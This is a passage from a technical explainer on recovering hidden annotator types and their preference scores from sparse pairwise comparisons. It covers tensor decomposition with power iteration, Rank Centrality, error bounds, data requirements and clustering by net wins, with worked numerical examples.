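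The procedure is called *whitening*, after white noise, because it makes the second moment equal in every direction. It reduces the problem to finding the right set of perpendicular vectors in a space with only as many dimensions as there are types. It doesn't solve the rotation problem, because the rotated population's profiles become (3/4, 1) and (−4/3, 1), which are also perpendicular.

### Power iteration

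Applying W to all three sides of M₃ gives a much smaller tensor,

H = Σ (1/√qₐ) vₐ ⊗ vₐ ⊗ vₐ,

where v ⊗ v ⊗ v is the array of all products of three entries of v. With r types, H has r³ entries. In the running example it has eight. The entries H₁₁₂, H₁₂₁, H₂₁₁ and H₂₂₂ equal 1 and the other four equal 0.

To find the vectors vₐ, the algorithm starts at a random point θ and repeatedly replaces it with the vector whose i-th entry is

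Σ Hᵢⱼₖ θⱼ θₖ,

where the sum runs over j and k. After each round it rescales the result to length 1. In the example, a round sends (s, t) to (2st, s² + t²) before rescaling. The table starts from the direction of (0.2, 1).

| Round | Point | Type B's component divided by type A's |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.196, 0.981) | 0.667 |
| 1 | (0.359, 0.933) | 0.444 |
| 2 | (0.557, 0.831) | 0.198 |
| 3 | (0.679, 0.734) | 0.039 |
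| 4 | (0.706, 0.708) | 0.0015 |
| 5 | (0.707, 0.707) | 0.000002 |

After five rounds the point matches type A's direction, (1, 1)/√2, to three decimal places. The last column shows why it converges so quickly. If the current point has components cₐ along the vectors vₐ, a round changes each component to cₐ²/√qₐ. With equal weights, each round therefore squares the ratio between two components, so a slightly larger component soon dominates. With unequal weights, each round squares the ratio between the values of cₐ/√qₐ. Starting from (−0.2, 1) would lead to type B's direction instead.

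A similar procedure for matrices, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the same matrix, wouldn't work here because the whitened second moment is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it leaves the vector unchanged. Matrices also can't distinguish a vector from its negative, and changing the sign of a profile reverses every preference. The third moment determines the sign because squaring makes every component positive, so a start at −vₐ moves to vₐ in one round.

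The iteration can fail if it starts at a point where the two leading components are exactly balanced. In the example, (0, 1) is such a point, and the iteration never leaves it. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that these starting points have measure zero. Starting near such a point only makes the iteration take longer. A ratio that starts at 0.98, for instance, would take nine rounds to fall below 0.0001.

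Once the algorithm has found a direction v, it computes its multiplier λ = Σ Hᵢⱼₖ vᵢvⱼvₖ. It then subtracts λ v ⊗ v ⊗ v from H and searches the remainder for the next type. This is called *deflation*. In the example λ is √2, so the algorithm subtracts 1/2 from every entry of H. The remainder contains only type B's term, so almost any starting point leads to type B's direction in one round.

### Back to profiles and weights

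The multiplier for type a is λₐ = 1/√qₐ, so the mixing weight is

qₐ = 1/λₐ².

The algorithm recovers the profile by undoing the whitening:

Pₐ = λₐ U Σ^(1/2) vₐ.

In the example, both multipliers are √2 and both weights are 1/2. For type A, λv is (1, 1), and undoing the whitening gives

¼(2, 1, −1) + ¼(0, 1, 1) = (1/2, 1/2, 0).

For type B, λv is (−1, 1), which gives

−¼(2, 1, −1) + ¼(0, 1, 1) = (−1/2, 0, 1/2).

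These are the original profiles, though the algorithm may find them in either order.

Another way to split up H is to flatten it into an r × r² matrix and use a standard matrix decomposition, which takes less computation. But Anandkumar and colleagues note that this method fails if two multipliers are equal and can be unstable if they are close. Equal multipliers mean equal mixing weights, as in the running example. Power iteration still works when the weights are equal.

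### Types that the coding can hide

Two groups with exactly opposite preferences violate the condition on the profiles. If the groups are equally large, their contributions to the third moment M₃ cancel, so every entry of M₃ is zero.

This limitation comes partly from coding outcomes as +1 and −1. Jain and Oh's original coding uses two entries per question, one for each possible answer. If one camp picks the first answer three quarters of the time and the other picks it a quarter of the time, the camps' entries are (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the same algorithm could in principle separate them, though the matrix would have twice as many rows and columns.

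A type with no preferences also breaks the condition, because its profile is all zeros, but this does little harm because such a type adds nothing to either moment. The algorithm still finds the other types with their correct weights. These weights sum to less than one, and the shortfall is the share of people who are indifferent. In the earlier example, half of the people have the scores (3, 3, 1) and the other half have (1, 1, 1). With exact moments, the algorithm would find one type with the profile (0, 1/2, 1/2) and a weight of 1/2.

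### The entries that the data do not contain

We can learn from the data only the entries of M₂ and M₃ in which all the pairs are different, although so far we have assumed that every entry is available. The entry of M₂ for pair (1, 2) with itself should be the average of Pₐ(1, 2)², which is 1/4 in the running example. But an annotator's recorded outcome is +1 or −1, so its square is always 1. After correcting for the chance of seeing the pair, every diagonal entry of the observed matrix is therefore 1, whatever people prefer.

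More data would not help. With ones on the diagonal, the matrix in the example has eigenvalues of 1.18, 1 and 0.82 instead of 3/8, 1/8 and 0, so they don't show how many types there are. Jain and Oh criticise earlier methods for crowdsourced labels because they used the observed matrix directly and so would not find the right answer even with unlimited data.

Having people judge the same pair twice would give the missing diagonal entries, because each equals μ² + τ, the average product of two independent judgements of that pair. But remembering earlier answers can distort later ones, and the third moment would also need some people to judge the same pair three times. SpectralDist instead computes the missing entries from the others.

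### Completing the second moment

This is possible because M₂ has rank 2 when there are two types, meaning that all its rows are linear combinations of two of them. Every 3 × 3 block of such a matrix has determinant zero. If a block has only one missing entry, this condition usually determines it.

The running example has too few pairs for such a block, but we can add two by bringing back answers 4 and 5, the very thorough and very short ones, and comparing each with answer 1. Type A's profile entries for the pairs (1, 4) and (1, 5) are 1/2 and −1/2, and type B's are −4/5 and 0. Now take the rows of M₂ for the pairs (1, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), and the columns for (1, 2), (1, 4) and (1, 5). The block is

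| | (1, 2) | (1, 4) | (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | d | 13/40 | −1/8 |
| (1, 3) | 1/8 | 1/8 | −1/8 |
| (2, 3) | −1/8 | −1/5 | 0 |

where d is the missing entry. The determinant is 1/160 − d/40, and it is zero only if d = 1/4, the correct value.

Relying on a single block would be risky with noisy data, so SpectralDist fits all the observed entries together. Jain and Oh use *alternating minimisation* to look for two N × r matrices, X and Y, for which XYᵀ matches M₂ off the diagonal.

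1. Set the diagonal to zero and use the r leading eigenvectors of the result as Y.
2. Hold Y fixed and choose X to minimise the squared error over the off-diagonal entries. This splits into N separate regressions, one for each row of M₂, each with r unknowns.
3. Replace Y with a tidied version of X whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1, and go back to step 2.
4. After enough rounds, take XYᵀ as the completed matrix, including its diagonal.

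Jain and Oh prove that this procedure converges to the true M₂ if the off-diagonal entries are exact, there are enough pairs, and a condition called *incoherence* holds. Incoherence rules out cases where most of the information is on the diagonal. Suppose everyone prefers the first answer in one pair and is indifferent about all the others. The only nonzero entry of M₂ is then on the diagonal, so the observed entries are all zero and no method could recover that entry from them.

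### Completing the third moment

The third moment, M₃, is missing every entry that uses the same pair more than once. SpectralDist only needs the small tensor H, so it looks for the H that best fits the available entries of M₃, without filling in the missing ones.

Setting the missing entries to zero and applying the whitening matrix would give the wrong H, because the true values of those entries aren't zero. The algorithm therefore removes the same entries from each candidate for H before comparing it with the data. It expands the candidate to full size by undoing the whitening, sets the entries in which a pair repeats to zero, and whitens the result. It then chooses the candidate that comes closest to the whitened data. Every step is linear, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem with r³ unknowns, and Jain and Oh give a direct formula for the solution.

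The algorithm doesn't need to store the full third moment, M₃. With 100 answers there are 4,950 pairs, so M₃ would have about 121 billion entries. Each annotator's row is mostly zeros, and the algorithm can whiten it first, form all products of three of the resulting r numbers, and subtract the part that comes from repeated pairs. Summing the results over annotators gives the whitened data directly.

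### Why three pairs are too few

The exact calculation for the running example used the diagonal entries, which a real study would not have. The next table counts the equations and unknowns when there are two types. The unknowns are the free parameters of a rank-2 matrix for M₂ and the distinct entries for H.

| Number of pairs | Observed entries of M₂ | Unknowns in M₂ | Observed entries of M₃ | Unknowns in H |
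|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 4 |
| 45 (all pairs of ten answers) | 990 | 89 | 14,190 | 4 |

With three pairs, each regression in the alternating minimisation has two equations and two unknowns, so it can fit the observed entries perfectly without finding the right diagonal. If the algorithm starts with the eigenvectors for the two largest eigenvalues, it settles in the first round on a diagonal of 0.177 for all three pairs, while the correct values are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The third moment's only observable entry is zero, so an H made entirely of zeros fits it perfectly, which would mean there are no types.

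SpectralDist ignores the average outcomes, so methods that use them can do more with three pairs. Subtracting the products of the averages from M₂ gives off-diagonal covariances of 1/8, −1/8 and −1/16. With two types, the covariance matrix has rank 1, so the missing variance for pair (1, 2) must be (1/8 × −1/8)/(−1/16) = 1/4. The other two variances follow in the same way, and the single entry of the third moment then gives the weights. This shortcut works only for two types, while SpectralDist handles any number if there are enough pairs.

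Five pairs are enough in the extended example if the moments are exact, but they may not be enough for the algorithm to succeed with real data. The proofs require more pairs when there are more types or when the types are more similar.

### Other ways around the missing diagonal

The simplest of the later methods, *diagonal deletion*, leaves the diagonal at zero. This removes the error from squaring outcomes, but *Inference for Heteroskedastic PCA with Missing Data* (2021) warns that it also introduces a bias, which can matter when one needs precise estimates. HeteroPCA, from *Heteroskedastic PCA* (2018), starts with a zero diagonal, finds the best approximation of rank r, copies that approximation's diagonal into the matrix, and repeats. HeteroPCA also fails on the three-pair example. With zeros on the diagonal, that matrix already has rank 2, so the approximation equals the matrix and the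 diagonal stays at zero.

Anandkumar and colleagues describe a way to avoid the diagonal. They divide the pairs at random into three groups and multiply only judgements from different groups, so no product includes the same pair twice. A linear transformation then makes the three groups comparable. Each group needs at least as many pairs as there are types, so two types require at least six pairs.

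This approach is simple, but it wastes data when annotators judge only a few pairs each. If the three groups of pairs are equally large, only about 22 percent of annotators who judge three pairs will have one in each group, and the rest add nothing to the third moment. SpectralDist uses every set of three different pairs, so it better suits the sparse data that Oh and Shah had in mind.

### Working with estimated moments

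Moments estimated from data have errors because they are averages over a limited number of annotators. Oh and Shah estimate M₂ from the first half of the annotators and M₃ from the second half, so that the errors in the two moments are independent. They say they do this to keep the technical arguments simple.

Sparse judgements make both estimates noisier. If each annotator judges three of 45 pairs, only one in 330 judges any particular two pairs, and only one in 14,190 judges any particular three. The algorithm doesn't need an accurate estimate of every entry of M₃, because H combines all of them into a few numbers. Extending Jain and Oh's analysis mostly meant showing how these errors shrink as the number of annotators grows, even when each annotator judges only a few pairs.

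Whitening can amplify the errors. It divides each direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, and it does this three times to the third moment, M₃. An error in M₃ along the direction with eigenvalue 1/8 therefore grows by a factor of 8^1.5, or about 23, while an error along the direction with eigenvalue 3/8 grows by a factor of only about 4. An eigenvalue of 1/100, which could come from a very small type or from two types with nearly identical profiles, would multiply the error by 1,000.

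An estimated H usually can't be split exactly into perpendicular terms. Anandkumar and colleagues therefore run the power iteration from many random starting points, keep the result with the largest multiplier, and run more rounds from there before deflating. They prove that if the error in H has size ε and ε is small enough, every estimated direction is within 8ε/λₐ of the true one and every estimated multiplier is within 5ε. They also show that the errors from subtracting imperfect estimates don't build up from type to type.

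Errors in the multipliers matter more for the weights, because qₐ is 1/λₐ². A multiplier that is 5 percent too large makes the weight about 9 percent too small. The calculation does not force the estimated weights to sum to one.

The developer also has to tell the algorithm how many types to look for. With exact moments, this number equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues of M₂. But noise makes all the eigenvalues nonzero, and completing the diagonal already requires knowing the number of types. Jain and Oh leave for future work a method for detecting how many types are large enough to matter.

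The results can serve as a starting point for other methods. Anandkumar and colleagues note that one step of Newton's method towards the parameters that make the data most probable often makes a moment estimate about as accurate as the data allow. *A Tensor-EM Method for Large-Scale Latent Class Analysis with Binary Responses* (2021) applies the same whitening and power iteration to yes-or-no data, then uses the result to start expectation-maximisation, an iterative method that can get stuck if its starting values are poor.

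Oh and Shah skip this refinement. Estimated profile entries can fall outside the range from −1 to +1, which is impossible for a real type, so they move each such entry to the nearest end of the range. They then pass each type's profile separately to Rank Centrality, which converts it into scores.

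## Turning a type's profile into scores with Rank Centrality

If a type's profile were exact, it would give the scores directly. An entry of 1/2 means a score ratio of 3 to 1, and multiplying such ratios along a chain of compared pairs gives the ratio between any two answers, even if nobody compared them directly. But the profile from tensor decomposition contains errors, so different chains give different ratios. Suppose the true profile for type A is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the estimate is (0.5, 0.5, 0.2). The first two estimated entries imply that answer 1 has three times the score of each of the others, so answers 2 and 3 have equal scores. But the third implies that answer 2 has 1.5 times the score of answer 3, so no set of scores fits all three entries.

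In a larger study, many chains connect any two answers, and most pairs may have no entry of their own. The second step of Oh and Shah's method combines all the entries into one set of scores per type. It uses Rank Centrality, an algorithm that Negahban, Oh and Shah introduced in *Rank Centrality* (2012) for the case where everyone shares one set of scores.

### A walk towards the winners

The algorithm works on the *comparison graph*, in which each answer is a point and a line joins two answers if the study compares them. Imagine a walker moving around this graph. From answer i, the walker picks one of its opponents at random, compares the two, and moves if the opponent wins. If d is the largest number of opponents that any answer has, the probability of moving from i to j is

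T(i, j) = (1/d) · P(j beats i).

Otherwise the walker stays at i. For a pair (i, j) with profile entry P, the walker moves from i to j with probability (1 − P)/(2d) and from j to i with probability (1 + P)/(2d).

Over time, the walker spends more of its steps at answers that tend to win. With exact BTL probabilities, the share of time spent at each answer is exactly proportional to its score. To see why, let πᵢ = wᵢ/W, where W is the sum of all the scores. Then

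πᵢ T(i, j) = (1/(dW)) · wᵢwⱼ/(wᵢ + wⱼ).

Swapping i and j leaves the right side unchanged, so πᵢ T(i, j) = πⱼ T(j, i), a condition called *detailed balance*. If the walker's position has distribution π, a move from i to j is as likely as a move from j to i, so the distribution stays the same after every step. If the comparison graph is connected, π is the only distribution that stays the same, and the distribution of the walker's position approaches π from any starting point.

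For type A in the running example, every answer has two opponents, so d is 2. The walker moves from answer 1 to answer 2 or 3 with probability 1/8 each, from answer 2 or 3 to answer 1 with probability 3/8, and between answers 2 and 3 with probability 1/4. The stationary distribution is (3/5, 1/5, 1/5), which is (3, 1, 1) rescaled to sum to one. Under this distribution, moves between answers 1 and 2 are equally likely in both directions, since 3/5 × 1/8 and 1/5 × 3/8 are both 3/40. If the walker is equally likely to start at each answer, its probability of being at answer 1 rises from 0.333 to 0.5, 0.563, 0.586 and 0.595 in four steps. The same calculation for type B gives (1/5, 3/5, 1/5).

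The divisor d must be the same for every answer. If the walker divided by each answer's own number of opponents, the stationary share would be proportional to the score times that number, so an answer with twice as many opponents as an equally good one would seem twice as good. Negahban and colleagues included an older algorithm of this kind in simulations with 400 items. Repeating each comparison more times did not eliminate its error or the Borda count's, but Rank Centrality's error kept falling in proportion to one over the square root of the number of repeats.

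The walk also accounts for the strength of opponents, which a simple win rate does not. In 2012, England and Scotland each won 60 percent of their one-day cricket matches, but Rank Centrality placed England third of 16 teams and Scotland twelfth.

### When an entry is wrong

For the estimated profile (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), the walker moves from answer 2 to answer 3 with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.3. The stationary distribution becomes (0.600, 0.223, 0.177). Answer 1's score is unchanged, but the ratio of answer 2's score to answer 3's is now 1.26. This falls between the ratio of 1.5 from the direct evidence and the ratio of 1 from the indirect evidence through answer 1.

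The new scores correspond to a profile of about (0.46, 0.54, 0.11), which differs noticeably from the estimate. A developer could check for such differences, since a large one means that either the estimate is noisy or the type doesn't follow the BTL model. The algorithm doesn't flag either problem. For example, it would give three equal scores to a type that prefers 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1 equally strongly.

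Extreme entries cause more trouble. If Oh and Shah's method has to cut both of answer 1's entries down to +1, the walker never leaves answer 1, and the other two answers get scores of zero. Small samples cause a similar problem in ordinary comparison data. When Negahban and colleagues ranked 83 drivers from the 2002 NASCAR season, the top two had each driven in only one race. Adding three imaginary wins to each side of every pair moved them to 11th and 12th place. Oh and Shah's algorithm has no such correction, but a developer could get a similar effect by shrinking every profile entry slightly towards zero.

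### The error bound

Oh and Shah bound the error in the scores by the error in the walker's transition probabilities. Let ε be the size of that error, measured as the most that the difference between the estimated and exact transition matrices can stretch a vector of length 1. If ε is small enough, then

‖ŵ − w‖ / ‖w‖ ≤ C · b^(5/2) · (1/ξ) · (d_max/d_min) · ε,

where ŵ and w are the estimated and true scores, each rescaled to sum to one, and C is a fixed constant.

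The proof tracks the error at each step of the walk. A step shrinks the existing error by some factor ρ below 1, but the wrong transition probabilities add a new error of about ε. The total settles near ε(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = ε/(1 − ρ), which is large if the starting point still affects the walk after many steps. The other terms in the bound describe what can slow the walk's convergence.

- **The score ratio b** is the largest score divided by the smallest. A walker at a dominant answer rarely leaves it. This slowdown contributes a factor of b², and a change in how the proof measures length contributes the remaining √b. For b = 3 the whole factor is about 16, and for b = 10 it is 316.
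- **The spectral gap ξ** measures how well connected the comparison graph is. It describes a simpler walker who moves to a random opponent at every step, regardless of who wins. The gap is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of that walker's transition matrix. If a study compares all pairs of ten answers, ξ is 0.89. If it splits them into two groups of five, compares all pairs within each group and links the groups by a single pair, ξ is only 0.07. An error in that one linking entry would shift the scores of a whole group relative to the other.
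- **The degree ratio d_max/d_min** compares the largest and smallest numbers of opponents. An answer with few opponents holds the walker longer, because the algorithm divides by d_max everywhere.

The bound is very conservative. In the running example, b is 3, ξ is 1/2 and every answer has two opponents. The wrong third entry gives ε = 0.1 and a relative error in the scores of about 0.05, but the formula gives 3.1 even without the constant C. The theorem doesn't actually cover this case, because it requires ε to be at most 0.008, which allows an error of only 0.016 in the third entry.

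It also excludes graphs whose answers split into two sets with comparisons only between the sets, as when a study only compares short answers with thorough ones. The simpler walker alternates between the sets forever, which makes ξ zero. Rank Centrality still works on such a graph because its own walker sometimes stays at the same answer.

### Why the errors are not independent

Negahban and colleagues proved that ε is at most on the order of √(log n/(k·d_max)) for n items, assuming that people compare each pair k times and that all outcomes are independent. Errors in different entries tend to cancel when the outcomes are independent.

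This argument fails for a profile from tensor decomposition because all its entries come from the same few estimated quantities. For example, if the estimated multiplier λ for a type is 5 percent too large, every entry in that type's profile is also 5 percent too large. Suppose an answer has nine opponents and each of its entries is off by about 0.1. The average of these errors is typically about 0.03 if they are independent, but it is still about 0.1 if they all have the same cause and sign.

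Oh and Shah therefore make no assumption about where the errors come from. They bound ε by 2/√d_max times the square root of the sum of the squared errors over the whole profile. This bound holds even when all the errors push in the same direction, but it doesn't get tighter when some of them cancel.

### Maximum likelihood

The usual alternative to Rank Centrality is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the scores that make the observed outcomes most probable. Reward models are trained on the same principle. A hidden type has no recorded outcomes of its own, but one can treat its estimated probabilities as the results of many imaginary comparisons, with each pair compared the same number of times.

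In their survey of the Bradley-Terry model, Fang and colleagues describe an iteration that starts with Rank Centrality and leads to the maximum likelihood scores. Each step divides the rate of moving between i and j by wᵢ + wⱼ, using the latest scores, and solves for the stationary distribution again. The table shows the results for the estimated profile (0.5, 0.5, 0.2).

| Method | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Ratio of answer 2 to answer 3 |
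|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| Rank Centrality | 0.600 | 0.223 | 0.177 | 1.26 |
| One further round | 0.599 | 0.230 | 0.171 | 1.34 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.599 | 0.230 | 0.171 | 1.34 |

Answers 2 and 3 have a combined score of 0.4, about half that of either pair containing answer 1. Dividing by the combined score therefore roughly doubles the weight of their direct comparison. This makes the result worse here because that comparison is the entry with the error.

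With ordinary independent comparisons, the choice of method seems to matter little. In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that the error of both methods was almost equal to the Cramér-Rao bound, a theoretical minimum for unbiased estimators. Rank Centrality was about ten times faster in the implementations they tried. Both methods also fail when the answers can be split into two sets and one set never wins against the other.

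Maximum likelihood loses much of its usual advantage when types are hidden, because its weights are designed for independent outcomes. The errors in an estimated profile are correlated, and there is no reason to expect those weights to suit them.

### Which pairs to compare

Lee, Makur and Singh (2026) point out in *Entrywise Error Bounds for Spectral Ranking with Semi-Random Adversaries* that extra comparisons can reduce the spectral gap that Rank Centrality's guarantees depend on. Suppose four equally good answers form a ring, each compared with its two neighbours. The gap of the Rank Centrality walk is 1/2. Also comparing one pair of opposite answers lowers it to 1/3, even though the study now has more information. Lee and colleagues proposed giving the comparisons different weights to restore the gap.

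A few months later, Yang and Ma (2026), in *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs*, proved that both methods have good guarantees without any reweighting. In the ring, the gap falls because d rises from 2 to 3, which makes the walker move less often. But a slower walker still spends the same share of time at each answer. Yang and Ma use a different measure, the *algebraic connectivity* λ. To define it, give each item a number xᵢ so that the numbers sum to zero and their squares sum to one. Then λ is the smallest possible value of

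Σ Lᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

where Lᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j and the sum runs over all pairs. New comparisons only add terms that are zero or positive, so λ can never fall. In the ring it is 2 both before and after the extra comparison. If λ is large enough, the error in every item's log-score is, with high probability, at most a constant times

b · (log n)^(3/2) / √λ

for both methods. The score ratio now enters as b instead of b^(5/2), and the degree ratio has disappeared, though this formula measures error differently from Oh and Shah's. The guarantee even holds if someone chooses the additional pairs after seeing the first outcomes.

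Yang and Ma illustrated this with human votes on 30 language models from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. They sampled two sets of 1,650 comparisons, with 110 comparisons per model in each. One set mostly repeated comparisons within groups of three models, which gave a typical λ of 8. The other spread comparisons across all the models, which gave a typical λ of 95. Both estimation methods came closer to reference scores from separate votes when the comparisons were spread out, and they performed similarly.

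These guarantees assume independent outcomes, so they would apply directly if annotators' types were recorded, but they don't cover profiles estimated by tensor decomposition. The advice to spread comparisons widely probably still holds, since Oh and Shah's bound also improves with better connectivity.

For maximum likelihood, Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, show how the error depends on the particular pair of items. They treat the graph as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire with a resistance of 1. If Rᵢⱼ is the effective resistance between i and j, the error in their estimated reward gap is, with high probability, at most a constant times

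√(Rᵢⱼ · log n) + (log n)²/λ,

provided that the score ratio is bounded and λ is large enough. With 100 direct comparisons between answers 2 and 3 and no others, the resistance between them is 1/100. Comparing each of them with answer 1 another 100 times adds an indirect route with a resistance of 2/100, which lowers the total to 1/150. By this measure, those 200 indirect comparisons are worth as much as 50 more direct ones.

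## How much data the method needs, and what competes with it

Oh and Shah combine the error bounds for tensor decomposition and Rank Centrality into one theorem. If three conditions hold and enough annotators take part, with high probability the method estimates every mixing weight to within ε and every type's scores to within a multiple of ε. The theorem gives a sufficient amount of data, which may be far more than the method needs. Nobody has worked out the values of its constants, so it is more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for planning a study.

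### The three conditions

Two of the conditions concern the second moment M₂, a matrix with a row and a column for each of the N compared pairs. When there are r types, σ₁ and σᵣ are its largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues.

- **Full rank.** M₂ must have rank r, so no type's profile can be a linear combination of the others.
- **Enough pairs, with the information spread out.** N must be at least a constant times r^3.5 · μ⁶ · (σ₁/σᵣ)^4.5, where μ measures incoherence.
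- **A well-connected comparison graph.** Chains of comparisons must link all the answers, and the spectral gap should not be close to zero.

Each pair has one entry in each of the r unit eigenvectors of M₂, and the sum of the squares of these entries is the pair's score. The value of μ² is the largest score divided by the average score. It equals 1 if every pair carries the same share of the information, and it is large if a few pairs carry most of it.

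In the running example, the sum is 2/3 for each of the three pairs, so μ is 1, the best possible value. The rank is 2, as it should be, and every answer is compared with the other two. But the eigenvalues are 3/8 and 1/8, so their ratio is 3, and the second condition requires about 1,600 pairs even if the unknown constant is 1. A study would need at least 57 answers to have that many pairs. The requirement is so large because the algorithm has to fill in the diagonal of M₂, and the diagonal matters less as the matrix grows.

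The third condition is the easiest to meet, because the developer chooses which pairs to compare. A random selection of about n log n pairs among n answers usually gives a large spectral gap.

### How the requirement grows

For equally common types with sufficiently different profiles, Oh and Shah put the number of annotators at

r^3.5 · n³ · (log n)⁴,

up to a constant, when each annotator judges a small fixed number of pairs. Doubling the number of types multiplies this by about 11. Doubling the number of answers multiplies it by 8 and by the growth of the logarithm, which makes 14 times in going from 100 answers to 200. With two types, the formula gives about 320,000 annotators for ten answers and 5 billion for a hundred.

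The number of types, r, must also be much smaller than n^(2/7), because r^3.5 can't exceed the number of pairs. Ignoring constants, this limit is about 7 for 1,000 answers, 3.7 for 100, and 1.9 for ten. Comparing all the pairs instead of n log n of them would raise the limit for 1,000 answers to about 42, but it would also require almost 400,000 times as many annotators, because the number needed grows with the cube of the number of pairs.

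The exponent 3.5 looks too low. It follows from the theorem only if all the eigenvalues of M₂ are close to N, but the eigenvalues are positive and add up to at most N, so the smallest can't exceed N/r. If they all equal N/r, the theorem's data requirement grows as r⁴ when there are many pairs and up to r^5.5 when there are barely enough. Doubling the number of types then multiplies the data needed by 16 to 45.

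The formula, however, seems to overstate how fast the required number of annotators grows with n. For two equally common types, the separate requirements in the proof grow only like N². Oh and Shah introduce an extra factor of N when they merge these requirements into one formula. Without that factor, the requirement for a hundred answers would fall from 5 billion annotators to roughly 11 million, which is still far more than any real study uses.

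### More judgements per annotator

The full theorem also shows what happens when each annotator judges ℓ pairs. The number of annotators is proportional to

(r N⁴ log N) / (q_min σ₁² ε²) · (1/ℓ² + σ₁/(ℓN) + r⁴σ₁⁴/σᵣ⁵),

where q_min is the smallest mixing weight. An annotator with three judgements supplies three products for the second moment and one for the third. With six judgements, these numbers rise to 15 and 20.

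While ℓ is small, the term 1/ℓ² dominates the first two terms, so doubling ℓ can reduce the number of annotators needed by more than half. With the eigenvalues of the running example, going from three judgements per annotator to six cuts those two terms to about a third, so the study needs about a third as many people and about 36 percent fewer judgements in total.

The savings in total judgements eventually stop, because the last term in the bracket doesn't depend on ℓ. For two types whose scores all lie between 1 and 2, Oh and Shah find that the number of annotators needed grows like N³ if each judges a few pairs, but like N² if each judges a fixed share of all N pairs. In the second case each annotator makes on the order of N judgements, so the total grows like N³ either way.

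### Small groups cost the most

The smallest mixing weight enters the formula several times, directly as q_min and also through ε, which must be smaller to get accurate scores when one type is rare. Suppose there are two types with perpendicular profiles of equal length. If one type's share falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, the theorem requires at least 100 times as many annotators, although a tenfold increase would be enough to keep the number of annotators of that type the same.

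The number of pairs the theorem requires rises even more, by a factor of about 570,000 (19^4.5), because the eigenvalue ratio goes from 1 to 19. This surely exaggerates the true difficulty, but it makes the guarantee almost useless for small minorities.

An absolute error of ε in the mixing weights also matters more for small groups. An error of two percentage points is minor for a group that makes up half the population, but it could mean estimating a 5 percent group at 3 or 7 percent.

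### Exactly opposed types

A perfectly polarised population fails the rank condition, as we saw earlier. If one type has the profile P and the other has −P, with weights q and 1 − q, then

M₂ = q PPᵀ + (1 − q)(−P)(−P)ᵀ = PPᵀ.

This has rank one, whatever the weights. A single type with the profile P would give the same second moment.

If a developer ran the algorithm anyway and set it to look for one type, it would return an impossible mixing weight. The whitened third moment would be the single number 2q − 1, which is 0.2 for a 60–40 split, so the estimated weight would be 1/0.2², or 25, although no weight can exceed 1. The estimated profile would be 0.2P, the average outcome over the population. The developer could at least tell from the weight that something was wrong.

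Nearly opposed types satisfy the rank condition, but the method needs far more data to learn them. For two equally common types whose profiles have equal length and a cosine similarity of −0.9, the eigenvalue ratio is again 19.

Oh and Shah offer a simpler test for when M₂ is well behaved. The weights should be similar, and the cosine of the angle between any two profiles should be below 1/(2r). The printed test is missing an absolute value around the cosine. Without it, opposed profiles pass because their cosine of −1 is below the threshold of 1/4 for r = 2, although the theorem doesn't cover them. With it, the running example also fails, since its profiles have a cosine of −1/2. M₂ may still be well behaved in that example, because the test is sufficient but not necessary.

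Random rankings of many items tend to give nearly perpendicular profiles, which suits the theorem. Groups that disagree over politics or values may not have such profiles. Coding each outcome with two entries, as Jain and Oh originally did, avoids the failure that occurs when two groups are exactly opposed. Clustering avoids it too, because opposed annotators are as far apart as possible.

### Clustering by net wins

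A more direct approach is to sort the annotators into groups and fit a BTL model to each group, as *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) does.

1. Split the comparisons at random into two sets, one for finding the groups and one for estimating scores.
2. For each annotator, count how often each item won and subtract how often it lost. The resulting list is the annotator's *net-win vector*.
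3. Stack these vectors in a matrix and replace it with its best approximation of rank r, which removes some of the noise.
4. Pick a random annotator, group them with everyone whose vector is close to theirs, and repeat with the remaining annotators until there are r groups.
5. Fit scores to each group by maximum likelihood.

If everyone in the running example judges all three pairs, type A's expected net wins are (1, −1/2, −1/2) and type B's are (−1/2, 1, −1/2).

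Counting net wins discards a lot of noise and little information. A row of comparisons among 100 items has 4,950 entries, but the net wins depend on only 99 independent combinations of them, which contain about 2 percent of the noise. These combinations keep most of the signal because a BTL profile entry is roughly half the reward gap when that gap is small, and reward gaps among 100 items have 99 degrees of freedom. Wu and colleagues show that even when reward gaps are enormous, a profile makes an angle of only about 35 degrees with the 99-dimensional space of these combinations, so two thirds of its squared length survives.

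For n items and m annotators, they prove that about

r · max(n, m) · log n · (log m)²

comparisons per type are enough to group all but a small fraction of annotators correctly and estimate their scores. The proof assumes types of equal size whose rewards are random and unrelated. It also comes with a large constant. With 1,000 items, 1,000 annotators and two types, the printed condition requires each person to judge about two thirds of all 499,500 pairs.

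Simulations with 1,200 items and 1,200 annotators confirmed that clustering net wins works with far fewer comparisons than clustering the raw rows of outcomes. Standard k-means never came close to finding the groups from the raw rows. Wu and colleagues also suggest choosing the number of groups by trying several and picking the one at which adding another group changes the estimated scores least. They tested this on 120 items, with about 357 judgements from each of 120 annotators.

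These are a lot of judgements per person, and clustering depends on them. Suppose each annotator in the running example judges the three pairs once. Even the best rule, given the true scores, would put a quarter of the annotators in the wrong group. Recruiting more annotators wouldn't help, because each new person is just as hard to classify. If a quarter of the "type A" group are really type B, the group's other judgements give answer 1 only 5/3 times the score of answer 2, when the true ratio is 3. Nine judgements per person, each as informative as the pair (1, 2), would reduce the error rate to 5 percent.

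The tensor method averages over all annotators without needing to assign each one to a type, so more annotators can make up for having only three judgements from each.

### Clustering by singular values

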